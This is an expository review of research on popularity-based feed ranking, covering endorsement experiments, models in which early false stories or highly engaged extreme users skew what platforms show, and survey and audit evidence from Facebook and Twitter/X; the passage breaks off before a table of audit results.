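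Among people who saw only the articles' sources, Republicans chose Fox News 38% of the time and Democrats 21%. Among those who also saw recommendations, the Republicans' figure was 25%, the rate expected from choosing at random among four articles. Democrats chose the left-leaning MSNBC 30% of the time without recommendations and 27% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw both sources and recommendations chose the heavily recommended article about 31% of the time.

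The second experiment was more realistic and its effect was much smaller. The researchers gave 141 students 15 minutes to browse 80 stories. Students opened 14.1% of endorsed stories and 12.9% of the others. They showed no clear preference for sources on their own political side, so there was no such preference for endorsements to reduce.

Anspach (2017), in *The New Personal Influence*, added entertainment and endorsements from people the reader knows, as in real feeds. He showed 105 students mock Facebook feeds, each with two political articles and two entertainment ones, and recruited their friends and relatives to supply genuine likes and comments. Likes and comments from friends and family made students more likely to choose political articles from either side. Likes and comments from strangers had no significant effect, which conflicts with Messing and Westwood's findings.

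Anspach suggests two reasons for the difference. His participants could choose entertainment instead of politics, and most did when there were no endorsements. His counts were also much less lopsided. Strangers gave the endorsed post 155 likes against 2 for the others, compared with 19,407 against 106 in an example from the earlier study. With only 105 students, he could have missed a small effect. The feeds with friends and with strangers also covered different topics, which makes them harder to compare.

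Later evidence supports the claim that endorsements affect what people choose to read. Awobamise and Jarrar (2019), in *Social Media Endorsement and Selective Exposure*, found that endorsements made readers in a Nigerian experiment less partisan in their choices. In a 2026 experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, strangers' like counts strongly affected clicks even when readers could see political labels, which suggests that endorsements need not come from friends to have an effect.

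But people can read an article from the other side without learning from it. In *Popularity or Partisanship?*, Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues (2025) showed political tweets to 803 teenagers and 1,000 adults in the United States. Higher popularity counts did not make the tweets more credible or change people's views on policy. Tweets that people disagreed with tended to push their views further in the opposite direction. Messing and Westwood assigned their recommendation counts at random, so their experiments also cannot show that following endorsements leads people to better articles.

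### What supporters of this view concede

An endorsement is useful evidence only if the endorser has judged the post, and many people who see an article never open it. Anspach and Carlson (2020), in *What to Believe*, cite an estimate that the average user clicks on about 7% of the hard news in their Facebook feed. People who endorse an article may be more likely to have read it, but many endorsements could still be based on the headline alone. Anspach and Carlson also warn that friends often add comments when they share an article, and that people who read only the comments may pick up mistakes that aren't in the article.

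Some endorsements don't represent anyone's judgement. Ciampaglia and colleagues note that fake reviews, automated accounts and campaigns that pose as grassroots support can inflate popularity, and a ranking that counts endorsements gives people a reason to fake them.

Supporters of popularity ranking can accept that it skews what people learn and still prefer it to the alternatives, since no platform can rank posts by truth. A chronological feed doesn't count endorsements, but Meta's chronological feed showed users more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed did.

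## The view that popular falsehoods can sustain themselves even among rational users

In the earlier example of a hundred stories, the false ones started out three times as popular as the true ones, and readers who knew nothing about how the platform picked stories kept endorsing them. The example did not explain how the false stories got ahead. The economists Dasaratha and He use a mathematical model to prove that bad luck early on can give false stories such a lead, and that these stories can stay popular even when users reason correctly, know the ranking rule and want to endorse only what is true.

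### The model

The users of a platform want to know which of two possible answers to a question is right, and at the start they consider both equally likely. They arrive one at a time, and each posts one new story from outside the platform, such as a local newspaper article or a scientific preprint. Each story supports the right answer with probability q, which is above one half, independently of the other stories. Economists call such a story a private signal because at first only one person has it. Here, a story is "true" if it supports the right answer and "false" if it supports the wrong one.

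The first K users only post. Every later user also sees a feed of K stories and endorses C of them, where C is at most half of K. A story starts with a popularity score of 1 and gains a point with each endorsement. The virality weight λ is again the chance that the platform fills a slot by popularity instead of at random.

Users know q, K, C, λ and how other users behave. They do not see any story's score or date, or know how many people came before them. Each true story they endorse gives them the same fixed benefit, so they use Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence) to work out which answer is more likely, and endorse as many stories on that side as they can.

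Two quantities describe the state of the platform. Viral accuracy, written x, is the share of all popularity points that belong to true stories. Sampling accuracy is the chance that any one slot in the feed holds a true story. Once many stories are on the platform, about a fraction q of them are true, so

*sampling accuracy = λx + (1 − λ)q*

Each new user adds 1 + C points, one for the story they post and C for their endorsements. The inflow accuracy function, φ(x), is the share of those new points that true stories can expect to receive when viral accuracy is x. If K is odd and everyone endorses whichever side has the majority in their feed, the function is

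*φ(x) = (q + C × P(most of the K stories are true)) / (1 + C)*

x tends to rise when φ(x) is higher than x, because the new points are on average more accurate than the old ones, and to fall when φ(x) is lower. At a fixed point, φ(x) equals x, so x has no tendency to move.

Dasaratha and He prove that x always settles at one of the fixed points, though which one may depend on chance. It settles because each user moves x by less than the one before. The t-th user changes it by roughly 1/t times the gap between the new points' accuracy and x. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so a steady push in one direction can move x any distance. The random ups and downs shrink in the same way, but they partly cancel, so their combined effect stays finite and the steady push eventually outweighs it.

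x can stay at a fixed point only if it tends to return there after a small disturbance. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, the expected share of new points always equals the current share, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall and can settle at any value.

### How seven early stories can decide the outcome

Take q = 0.55, K = 7, C = 3 and λ = 1, so that popularity alone fills the feed, and suppose everyone endorses three stories from the majority side. The function becomes

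*φ(x) = (0.55 + 3 × P(at least 4 of 7 stories are true)) / 4*

| Viral accuracy now (x) | Chance that most of the seven stories are true | Accuracy of new points, φ(x) | x tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 14% | rise |
| 15% | 1% | 15% | stay |
| 30% | 13% | 23% | fall |
| 48% | 46% | 48% | stay, but only just |
| 60% | 71% | 67% | rise |
| 88% | over 99% | 88% | stay |
| 95% | over 99% | 89% | fall |

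The fixed points at about 15% and 88% are stable. The one at about 48% is a tipping point, since x moves away from it after any small disturbance. It is slightly below one half because the stories users bring from outside are more often true than false.

Suppose that five of the first seven stories are false, which has a 12% chance of happening. Viral accuracy then starts at 2/7, or 29%, and the eighth user has an 11% chance of seeing a majority of true stories. Most likely they see mostly false ones and endorse three of them, which makes false stories more likely to fill the ninth user's feed. If each user adds true and false points in exactly the expected proportions, viral accuracy falls to about 19% after ten more users and gets close to 15% after a few hundred.

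Throughout, 55% of the stories users post are true. But at the lower fixed point, only about one user in a hundred sees mostly true stories. Of the four points each user adds, true stories receive an average of 0.55 from the new post and only about 0.03 from the three endorsements. Their 15% share of popularity therefore comes almost entirely from new posts.

If five of the first seven stories had been true, viral accuracy would have risen to 88% by the same arithmetic, and more than 99% of users would have endorsed true stories. The two platforms have the same rules, kind of users and quality of sources.

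The lower fixed point is a misleading steady state, a stable long-run outcome in which most of the stories shown support the wrong answer. Social confirmation bias sustains this state because the evidence that would change users' minds is on the platform but rarely appears in their feeds.

### What changes as the virality weight rises

The next table repeats the calculation for other virality weights, keeping the other numbers and the habit of following the majority.

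| Virality weight (λ) | Informative outcome: true stories' share of popularity | Users who then see a true majority | Misleading outcome: true stories' share of popularity | Users who then see a true majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 61% | none | – |
| 0.3 | 63% | 66% | none | – |
| 0.6 | 78% | 86% | none | – |
| 0.76 | 85% | 95% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 99% | 16% | 3% |
| 1 | 88% | over 99% | 15% | 1% |

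Up to a threshold, popularity ranking helps users learn, as its supporters expect. A story that reached the feed because people endorsed it also reflects what those people saw in their own feeds, so a handful of popular stories can provide the evidence of many stories picked at random. Dasaratha and He prove that below the threshold there is only one long-run outcome. In that outcome, true stories' share of popularity is higher than their share of the stories posted, and it grows with λ.

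The threshold in this case is about 0.76. Below it, the stories that the platform picks at random include enough true ones to undo an early run of bad luck. At the threshold, the function φ just touches the level at which x stops rising, at 31%, far from the good outcome at 85%. If x starts low, its upward drift slows so much near 31% that it may never get past. Dasaratha and He show that random variation can die away too quickly to push it past that point, extending a result that Pemantle proved for urns in 1991.

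Average accuracy therefore drops abruptly at the threshold. If a platform raised its virality weight in small steps, learning would improve with each step until one step crossed the threshold and introduced a chance that most people end up wrong. A misinformation campaign could have a similarly abrupt effect on a platform close to its threshold.

### Why rational users do not prevent it

Following the majority is sensible, but rational users will stop if it no longer serves them. So Dasaratha and He look for an equilibrium, a way of choosing endorsements that is best for each user when everyone else uses it too. They prove that, at or above the threshold, every equilibrium that treats the two answers alike has at least one misleading steady state in a large population.

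Above the threshold, every equilibrium has at least one misleading steady state. If an equilibrium had none, the feed would be a better guide to the truth than a user's own story, and each user would do best to follow the feed's majority. But when everybody follows the majority, a misleading steady state exists. Users could keep falsehoods from taking hold if enough of them relied on their own stories, but the feed would then be so reliable that each of them would prefer to follow it.

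A weak nudge toward accuracy may not be enough to remove a misleading steady state. Suppose a user gains u from endorsing a true story, and the platform adds a reward of v for endorsing a story that agrees with what the user has learned elsewhere. Dasaratha and He show that if the feed has an even number of stories and the virality weight is above the threshold, a misleading steady state survives whenever v is below (2q − 1)u. When q is 0.55, it survives any nudge worth less than a tenth as much to the user as endorsing a true story. A stronger nudge might also fail, because the result covers only nudges below this bound.

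Above the threshold, users know that the platform may have converged on the wrong answer, but they cannot tell whether it has, because a feed full of false stories supporting an answer looks just like one full of true stories. Their best response is to treat the feed as weaker evidence and give more weight to their own story.

Dasaratha and He used simulations to measure how much this caution helps. They kept q at 0.55 and C at 3, and tried feeds of six, eight and ten stories, with λ rising in steps of 0.02 from just above the threshold to 1. The table gives selected results for ten stories. A "6–4 feed" has six stories on one side and four on the other. A user's own story, taken alone, justifies 55% confidence in the side it supports.

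| Virality weight (λ) | Belief that a 6–4 feed justifies in the larger side | Chance that users follow their own story against a 6–4 feed | Chance of a misleading outcome | True stories' average share of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.718 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| 0.72 | 59% | 0% | 27% | 70% |
| 0.76 | 55% | 0% | 30% | 67% |
| 0.92 | 55% | 96% | 23% | 73% |
| 1 | 51% | 100% | 28% | 68% |

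Crossing the threshold makes the same feed far less convincing. At λ = 1, ten stories out of ten on one side justify only 82% confidence in that side, compared with 88% if the platform had picked the stories at random.

The chance of a misleading outcome falls as λ increases from 0.76 to 0.92, because users increasingly set aside a narrow majority and endorse according to their own stories, which adds independent evidence to the popularity scores. By 0.94, they always do this when the feed is split 6–4. They still follow a 7–3 majority, so they can't adjust any further in this way, and the risk rises again.

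Across all 33 combinations of feed length and virality weight, the platform reached a misleading outcome in 23% to 36% of cases. When it did, reading the feed lowered the average user's belief in the right answer from 50% to between 29% and 37%. Just below the threshold, users' average belief in the right answer after reading the feed is about 95%. Above it, the average is between 66% and 81% even when the platform has settled on the truth, because users have to allow for the possibility that it hasn't.

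These results also partly support popularity ranking, because ranking heavily by popularity still gives true stories a larger share of popularity than picking stories at random does. Across the simulated cases above the threshold, true stories held between 62% and 73% of the popularity on average, compared with 59% to 61% in the model when λ is 0. Ranking this heavily still does much worse than using a weight just below the threshold.

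A high virality weight concentrates users' errors on some of the questions. With random picks, nearly four users in ten endorse the wrong side on any question, but the majority endorses the right one. With a high virality weight, the large majority is right on most questions but wrong on a quarter or a third of them. This is worse wherever a society decides by majority, or where one widely shared mistake does more harm than the same number of scattered ones.

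### What moves the threshold

Dasaratha and He prove that misleading steady states appear at lower virality weights when stories are less accurate, users endorse more stories, or feeds are longer. In each case, users get a lot of evidence from one another relative to what they bring from outside.

In the example with seven stories and three endorsements, the misleading steady state would disappear if about 82% of stories were true instead of 55%, even with popularity alone filling the feed. The number of endorsements also matters, because each user's new story is the only addition to the platform that popularity has not influenced. New stories make up a quarter of all points when each user makes three endorsements, and half when each makes one. With one endorsement per user, the example has no misleading steady state at any virality weight.

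Longer feeds work in the opposite direction to what one might expect, since a reader who sees more stories would normally learn more. For feeds of six, eight and ten stories, the threshold is 0.88, 0.78 and 0.72. (Seven stories give 0.76, slightly lower than eight, because users with an even number sometimes see a tie and then follow their own story.)

For very long feeds, the threshold falls much further. If almost all endorsements go to false stories, true stories get points only for being posted, which is 0.55 out of every 4, or about 14%. The chance that a slot holds a true story is then λ × 14% + (1 − λ) × 55%, which drops below one half once λ passes 0.12. If each slot is even slightly more likely to hold a false story than a true one, a long enough feed will almost certainly contain mostly false stories. People who scroll through hundreds of posts could therefore be at risk from a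 much weaker preference for popular posts than the simulations with six to ten stories suggest.

### What the model predicts about popular posts

The model also predicts that, in every steady state with λ above zero, popularity follows a power law among the most popular true stories and among the most popular false ones, but with different exponents. A lower exponent means that very popular stories are more common.

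When λ is 1, each kind of story behaves like a separate version of Simon's rich-get-richer model. The exponent is again 1 + 1/(1 − α), where α is now the fraction of that kind's new points that come from new posts instead of endorsements. The table applies this to the example with seven stories.

| | True stories: exponent | True stories never endorsed | False stories: exponent | False stories never endorsed |
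|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative outcome | 2.18 | 54% | 34 | 97% |
| Misleading outcome | 19 | 95% | 2.15 | 54% |

A platform will have some enormous hits if the exponent is near 2.2, but practically none if it is 19 or 34. When λ is lower, the random picks spread endorsements more evenly, and the winning side's exponent rises a little. At λ = 0.9, for example, true stories in the informative outcome have an exponent of 2.27.

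Below the threshold, the most popular stories should mostly be true. In every misleading steady state, false stories should have the heavier tail, meaning that very high counts are more common among them than among true stories.

Researchers could in principle use this to look for misleading steady states by comparing the counts of true and false posts on one disputed question at a time. A power law alone would be weak evidence, because many other processes produce one. Even a heavier tail for false stories would have a rival explanation. Dasaratha and He note that Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in 2018 that false news spread more widely on Twitter than accurate news, and that other researchers attributed this to false stories being more interesting. If people endorse false stories because they enjoy them, those stories will dominate the top of the distribution even without early bad luck.

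### How this differs from herding

Economists showed well before social media feeds existed that rational people can copy one another into a mistake. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues illustrate the idea in a 2021 survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something that may be good or bad. Each person has a private signal and sees what everyone before them did, but not their signals.

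Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he does the same as Ann. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was too, so she adopts even if her own is unfavourable.

Her choice therefore gives Dan no information about her signal. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people do best to ignore their own signals. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol chooses as if she were first.

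When signals are right 55% of the time, a cascade has a 75% chance of having begun by the time Carol chooses, and the group has a 43% chance of eventually settling on the wrong option. If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, they would all end up with the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

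In a misleading steady state, as in a cascade, early errors lead rational people astray although the group as a whole has enough information to get the answer right. But in a cascade, nobody acts on new private signals, so nobody else can learn from them. In the model by Dasaratha and He, the falsehood survives even though true information keeps arriving and influencing people. Every new user posts what they know, and their own story can still decide what they endorse. With ten stories and λ at 1, about 7% of users in the misleading outcome see a feed close enough to evenly split that they follow their own story.

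The two kinds of error also differ in how easily new evidence can end them. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile, because people in one are close to indifferent. If Ann and Bob both adopt and Carol's signal is unfavourable, she is only 52% confident in her choice. One public report against adopting, from a source that is right 60% of the time, would make the next person follow their own signal again.

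In a feed, the false side's lead grows in absolute terms with every user. In the earlier example at its lower fixed point, with 10,000 popularity points on the platform, someone would have to add about 6,400 true endorsements at once to lift true stories past the 48% tipping point. With a million points, it would take about 640,000. A public announcement outside the platform could still change people's minds directly, but the model doesn't include such announcements.

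### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes a single question with two possible answers, so it fits a question such as whether a vaccine causes a particular illness better than it fits an open-ended political argument. Dasaratha and He say their results hold even if users don't start out exactly undecided. The assumption that stories are independent is stronger. Many news articles repeat the same agency report or press release, so a platform's first hundred stories may contain only a few separate pieces of evidence, which would make a bad start more likely.

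The model also assumes that stories can circulate forever, whereas most posts on real platforms soon stop gaining endorsements. If old endorsements stop counting, a single user's influence no longer shrinks towards zero, so a lucky run of true stories could probably shift the platform back towards the truth. The falsehood might then last a long time but not forever.

Dasaratha and He assume that users want to endorse truths, partly because experiments by Pennycook and colleagues found that people prefer to share news from more trustworthy sources. This assumption favours learning, which makes the negative result more striking. The proof needs only a weaker condition, that following the majority is best when no misleading steady state exists. This also holds for users who simply like endorsing what is popular. Users who cared mainly about the platform's long-run accuracy might behave differently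 and avoid the problem.

People also endorse stories for reasons unrelated to truth or popularity. McAdams (2025), in *Social Attention and Information Transmission*, points out that people judge stories by how funny or emotionally resonant they are, and extends a model of story-sharing to include such traits. False stories can get ahead without an unlucky start if they have more of this appeal than true ones, though the same appeal can also favor true stories.

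The view faces a more serious challenge if users check what they read. In *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024), users also want to pass on true stories, but they can tell true from false only by paying attention, which takes effort. They pay little attention when false stories are rare in their feeds and more when false stories are common and look plausible.

The spread of falsehood then makes people more watchful, which partly limits it. In Dasaratha and He's model, the spread instead makes people more convinced, because users can judge a story only by comparing it with other stories. This self-reinforcing loop is therefore more plausible for claims that ordinary readers cannot check, such as those about a drug's long-term effects, than for a doctored photograph that an image search would expose.

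The first version of Dasaratha and He's model shows users no endorsement counts, but most platforms display at least some, so a second version addresses this. Each user sees one feed with a random selection of everything people have posted and a separate feed of viral stories, like a sidebar of trending topics. Whenever a user endorses a story from the random feed, the platform has a fixed chance of adding a copy to the pool of viral stories. Users know which feed is which and can weigh them differently.

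A misleading steady state still appears in every equilibrium if the viral feed is long enough and the random feed has a better than even chance of containing at least C false stories, since these are the ones that can go viral. With q at 0.55 and three endorsements (C = 3), a random feed of six stories is long enough.

Users in this version see an unbiased sample, and the viral feed still misleads them. But they know only that a story is viral, not how many endorsements it has. Dasaratha and He leave out exact counts because including them makes the mathematics too complicated. Users who saw the counts could correct for selection much better, as in the earlier pool of a hundred stories.

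The model leaves out personalization, so every user draws from the same pool with the same scores. On X, reactions from people with similar behaviour matter most. If a platform consisted of ten groups that never saw one another's endorsements, chance would affect each group's early endorsements separately. Using the 28% risk from the simulation with ten stories and λ at 1, the chance that at least one group settled on the wrong answer would be 96%, but there would be almost no chance that all ten did. Real groups overlap, so the outcome would lie somewhere between independent errors and a single shared error.

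The model assumes that users understand the feed, which makes it more optimistic than it might otherwise be. Users who mistook the feed for a random sample would have no reason to become more cautious above the threshold. Dasaratha and He also hold λ constant in their main results, but prove that a platform can nearly eliminate the risk by raising λ only after a discussion has gathered enough independent stories.

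Nobody can read λ from X's code or any other platform's formula, so it is unclear which side of the threshold a real feed is on. Dasaratha and He do not test the theory on any controversy. To test it, researchers would need to follow questions with known answers from the first posts onwards, and check whether users stayed wrong about those that happened to start with a run of false posts but not about similar questions that didn't.

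## The view that the most engaged users skew the ranking for everyone

In the model by Dasaratha and He, every user endorses the same number of stories, but on real platforms a minority of users supplies most of the likes, shares and replies. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded what 1,023 X users did over 24 hours. The users viewed posts 31,536 times, and the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers could analyse came from 149 people.

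Relying on those 149 people would matter little if they had the same views as everyone else, because they would be a small but representative sample. Researchers who blame the most engaged users argue that they are unrepresentative. If people with extreme views endorse more than others do, endorsements overrepresent those views before the platform ranks anything.

### A model in which extreme users endorse more

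*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, users want to know the true value of some quantity, such as a vaccine's net benefit. Each user starts with a view of what it is, and each news item reports a value. The starting views and the reported values both follow bell curves centred on the truth.

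A midpoint divides the scale into two sides, and in the main version of the model the truth lies at this midpoint. Users can tell from a headline which side an item is on, but they have to click to find out how far from the midpoint it is. They arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

- The user clicks on one item. Most users favour items on their own side, while the rest favour the other side or have no preference. Position bias also matters, because each step up the list multiplies an item's chance of a click by a fixed factor between 1 and 2.
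- The user reads the item and may endorse it. They only do so if its value is within half a standard deviation of their own view, and even then only if they are the kind of person who endorses things.
- The platform gives the item 1 point for the click, plus η points if the user endorsed it, and ranks the items by total points for the next user.

The endorsement weight η is therefore how much more an endorsement counts than a click. The other important assumption concerns who endorses. In the simplest version, the chance that a user is willing to endorse anything is

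*1 − e^(−z²/2)*

where z is the distance between their view and the midpoint, in standard deviations. Someone exactly at the midpoint never endorses anything. Someone one standard deviation away is willing to endorse 39% of the time, and someone two away 86% of the time.

### Why clicks come to follow endorsements

If η is 0, only clicks count. Users can't see how extreme an item is before they click, so they are equally likely to click moderate and extreme items on the same side. The distribution of clicks then has the same shape as the distribution of available items, with a single peak at the truth.

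Endorsements peak at two points, a little over one standard deviation from the truth on either side. Many users have views close to the truth, but few of them endorse anything. Nearly everyone who agrees with an item far from the truth endorses it, but hardly anyone agrees with such items.

Germano and colleagues show that in the long run, the number of clicks on items with a given value is approximately proportional to

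*(1 + η × share of readers who endorse such an item) × number of such items*

As η grows, the second term in the bracket outweighs the 1, and clicks are distributed more like endorsements. The table shows an example in which users' views and the items have the same spread. The last three columns give the number of clicks for every 100 clicks on items at the truth.

| Item's distance from the truth | Readers with views close enough to endorse it | Share of those who do | Clicks, η = 0 | Clicks, η = 10 | Clicks, η = 100 |
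|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 4% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 standard deviation | 24% | 35% | 61 | 97 | 230 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6% | 80% | 14 | 18 | 32 |

The peak at the truth is almost gone at η = 10, and at η = 100 there is a dip in the middle with a peak on each side.

Moderate users contribute to this skew although they endorse very little. Extreme users' endorsements push an item up the list, where position bias brings it more clicks. Many of those clicks come from moderates who could not tell from the headline how extreme the item was. The formula assumes, as an approximation, that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity. Simulations of the model with 20 items support this approximation.

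### What the model predicts

Germano and colleagues measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items that users click. To measure polarization, they add up the values of the items that right-side users click, subtract the total for left-side users, and divide the size of the difference by the number of users.

Suppose the truth is 0, two left-side users click on items at −4 and +1, and two right-side users click on items at +4 and −1. Misinformation is (4 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. The right-side total is 3 and the left-side total is −3, so polarization is (3 − (−3)) / 4 = 1.5. When the two groups are the same size, polarization is half the gap between their averages.

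In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the misinformation index from 2.4 to 3.6 and the polarization index from 1.8 to 2.8. Using the straight-line approximation, Germano and colleagues also prove that both indices and total engagement rise with η, provided the items are no more spread out than users' views. They call this "crowding out the truth". The accurate items are still on the platform, but they sink down the list because they get few endorsements.

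The result depends on extreme users endorsing more than others. If everyone is equally willing to endorse, raising η from 0 to 100 instead reduces misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarization from 1.8 to 1.3. Most users' views are close to the truth, so most endorsements then go to accurate items, and popularity ranking pools knowledge much as its supporters claim.

Which case applies probably depends on the subject. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study of more than 10 million American Facebook users by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. In that study, shares of political and other serious news had two peaks, one towards each end of the political spectrum, but shares of sport and entertainment did not. Germano and colleagues also cite research by Braghieri and colleagues, who found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to be heavily shared on Facebook.

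The assumption that the truth lies at the midpoint is harder to defend. It means the misinformation index measures how extreme the clicked items are, but the right answer to many factual questions is far from the middle of public debate. Germano and colleagues consider a case where the midpoint is 0 and the truth is 6. Users with accurate views are then far from the midpoint and endorse a lot, so a higher η can reduce misinformation. The model therefore gives better grounds for expecting extreme posts to spread than for expecting false ones to.

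Both indices also measure clicks rather than beliefs. Users' views never change in the model, unlike in Dasaratha and He's. If clicking on extreme items made users more extreme, they would endorse more, and the effect would presumably be stronger.

Germano and colleagues also add personalization to their model. The platform keeps a separate ranking for each side and multiplies points from the other side's users by 1 − p, where p is the degree of personalization. Raising p increases engagement and polarization, whether or not extreme users endorse more. It has little effect on misinformation, because users mainly replace clicks on the other side's items with clicks on items from their own side that are equally far from the truth.

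Full personalization and the highest possible η are best for engagement, but no personalization and an η close to 0 are best for keeping both indices low. Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms on endorsements because of this conflict.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave much more weight to comments, shares and reactions, which corresponds to a higher η in the model. Facebook also began multiplying the weight of some interactions between non-friends by 0.3 to 0.5, which resembles an increase in personalization.

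Germano and colleagues used surveys to check whether people's politics became more extreme after the update. They compared the change among people more exposed to the update with the change among people less exposed. The difference is an estimate of the update's effect, provided both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

In Italy, the researchers used interviews conducted by the polling company Ipsos from June 2017 to June 2018. Ipsos did not ask about Facebook, so they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. About 60% of Italians used Facebook at the time. In the United States, they used six Pew Research Center surveys conducted between January 2016 and July 2019, and compared Facebook users with users of other social media.

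The table gives the estimates that adjust for the most other factors. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors.

| Country and outcome | Responses | Average before the update | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: places self outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right | 26,558 | 36% | +4.6 points | 1 to 8 points |
| Italy: affective polarization index | 14,837 | 1.21 | +0.067 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
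| United States: "very liberal" or "very conservative" | 11,234 | 19% | +7.2 points | 1 to 14 points |

The first Italian effect appeared in the third month after the update, when the gap between the two groups first became significant. The groups had not differed significantly in the months before the update.

The effect on affective polarization is about 0.12 standard deviations, based on the table in the 2025 working paper, which gives an effect of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.57. The paper's text gives the figure as "around 0.9". The index measures affective polarization only indirectly, because the researchers inferred warmth and hostility from how likely people said they were to vote for each party.

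Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the update, and the campaign may have affected people who followed politics online differently from those who did not. Germano and colleagues repeated the analysis, dropping the interviews from January to March and adding interviews up to December. The estimates rose slightly, to 5.0 points and 0.080. This makes a short-lived campaign effect less likely, but a campaign can change people's politics for longer than a few weeks.

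The American comparison avoids the Italian election and identifies Facebook users directly, but it covers few points in time. Nine months passed between the last survey before the update and the first one after it, so the estimate would include anything else that affected Facebook users differently during those months. The estimate also ranges from 4.4 to 7.3 points depending on the adjustments, and the lowest figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

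These surveys provide some evidence that the update made people's politics more extreme, but much less about why. Facebook increased the weight of endorsements and personalization at the same time, and the researchers did not observe anyone's feed. They also did not measure whether people held false beliefs.

### Two experiments with ranked news

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet, Germano, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested the mechanism on people in the United States. As in D'Ignazi's experiment on displayed like counts, participants chose one of ten articles on each of four topics, with two articles from each of five political positions. After reading each chosen article, they reported whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither on social media.

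The first experiment checked the model's assumptions about behaviour. The researchers showed the articles to 432 people in random order, and found all three patterns that the model needs:

- Position bias was mild. Each step up the list made an article 1.09 times as likely to get a click, so the top article had about twice the bottom one's chance.
- People preferred articles that matched their own position. If they had ignored politics, they would have chosen such an article 20% of the time. Centrists did so about 40% of the time and people at the extremes about 30%.
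- About 50% of people on the extreme left and 47% on the extreme right would endorse the article they had read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

The last difference is much smaller than the one in the theoretical model, where users at the midpoint never endorse anything. All else being equal, a real platform would therefore probably need a larger η to produce the same distortion. But people in the experiment were less concentrated in the middle than the model assumes.

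Many participants who described themselves as moderate in general took an extreme position on some topics. Different people may therefore skew the ranking on vaccination and the ranking on immigration, and some of them may be moderate about most other topics.

In the second experiment, participants' choices changed the ranking that later participants saw. The researchers recruited 1,534 people and divided each topic's participants between two ranking systems. One counted only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other gave endorsements a weight of 100 and kept separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, each based only on that group's behaviour. The researchers ran each system three times per topic, making 24 rankings with about 250 participants each.

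The table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list and 10 is the bottom.

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, same for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalized with endorsements, left-wing users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalized with endorsements, centrist users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
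| Personalized with endorsements, right-wing users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

When the ranking counted only clicks, centrist articles ranked highest. Under the other system, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

D'Ignazi and colleagues also calculated two overall measures. Extremism is how far the clicked articles are from the centre on average, and polarization is the gap between the average positions of the articles that right-wing and left-wing participants clicked. Extremism rose on all four topics, but the increase was not statistically significant for climate change. Polarization rose on every topic except gender policies.

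These significance tests treat each click as independent, although participants who see the same ranking influence one another. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers grouped consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. But each system had only three rankings per topic, so a test that treats each ranking as one observation could not give a significant result. Even if all three rankings under one system were more extreme than all three under the other, chance alone would produce that one time in twenty.

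The researchers tested personalization and endorsement weight only in combination, which is the bigger problem for the claim about engaged users. To separate the two effects, they simulated users who behaved like the participants in the first experiment. Both changes increased extremism and polarization in the simulations. Personalization alone raised polarization more than endorsement weight did on every topic, and it raised extremism at least as much. Much of the 20% increase in clicks on extreme articles could therefore come from separating the groups rather than from the influence of people who endorse a lot.

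The simulations predicted the experimental results well, with a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and observed values for both measures across the four topics and two systems. This agreement makes the simulated split between the two causes more credible, but it doesn't replace an experiment that tests all four combinations.

The researchers measured what people clicked, not whether their beliefs changed. They also classified articles by the outlet's politics and did not assess accuracy, so the experiment tests the model's prediction about polarization but not the one about misinformation. Participants only reported which articles they would endorse, and could endorse each one only once. On a real platform, the most engaged users can comment repeatedly and endorse hundreds of posts a day, which could make the effect stronger.

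### Audits of Twitter and X

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of what engagement-based ranking selects in real Twitter feeds. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

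The table shows how tweets in the engagement-based feed differed from those in the chronological one, in standard deviations.

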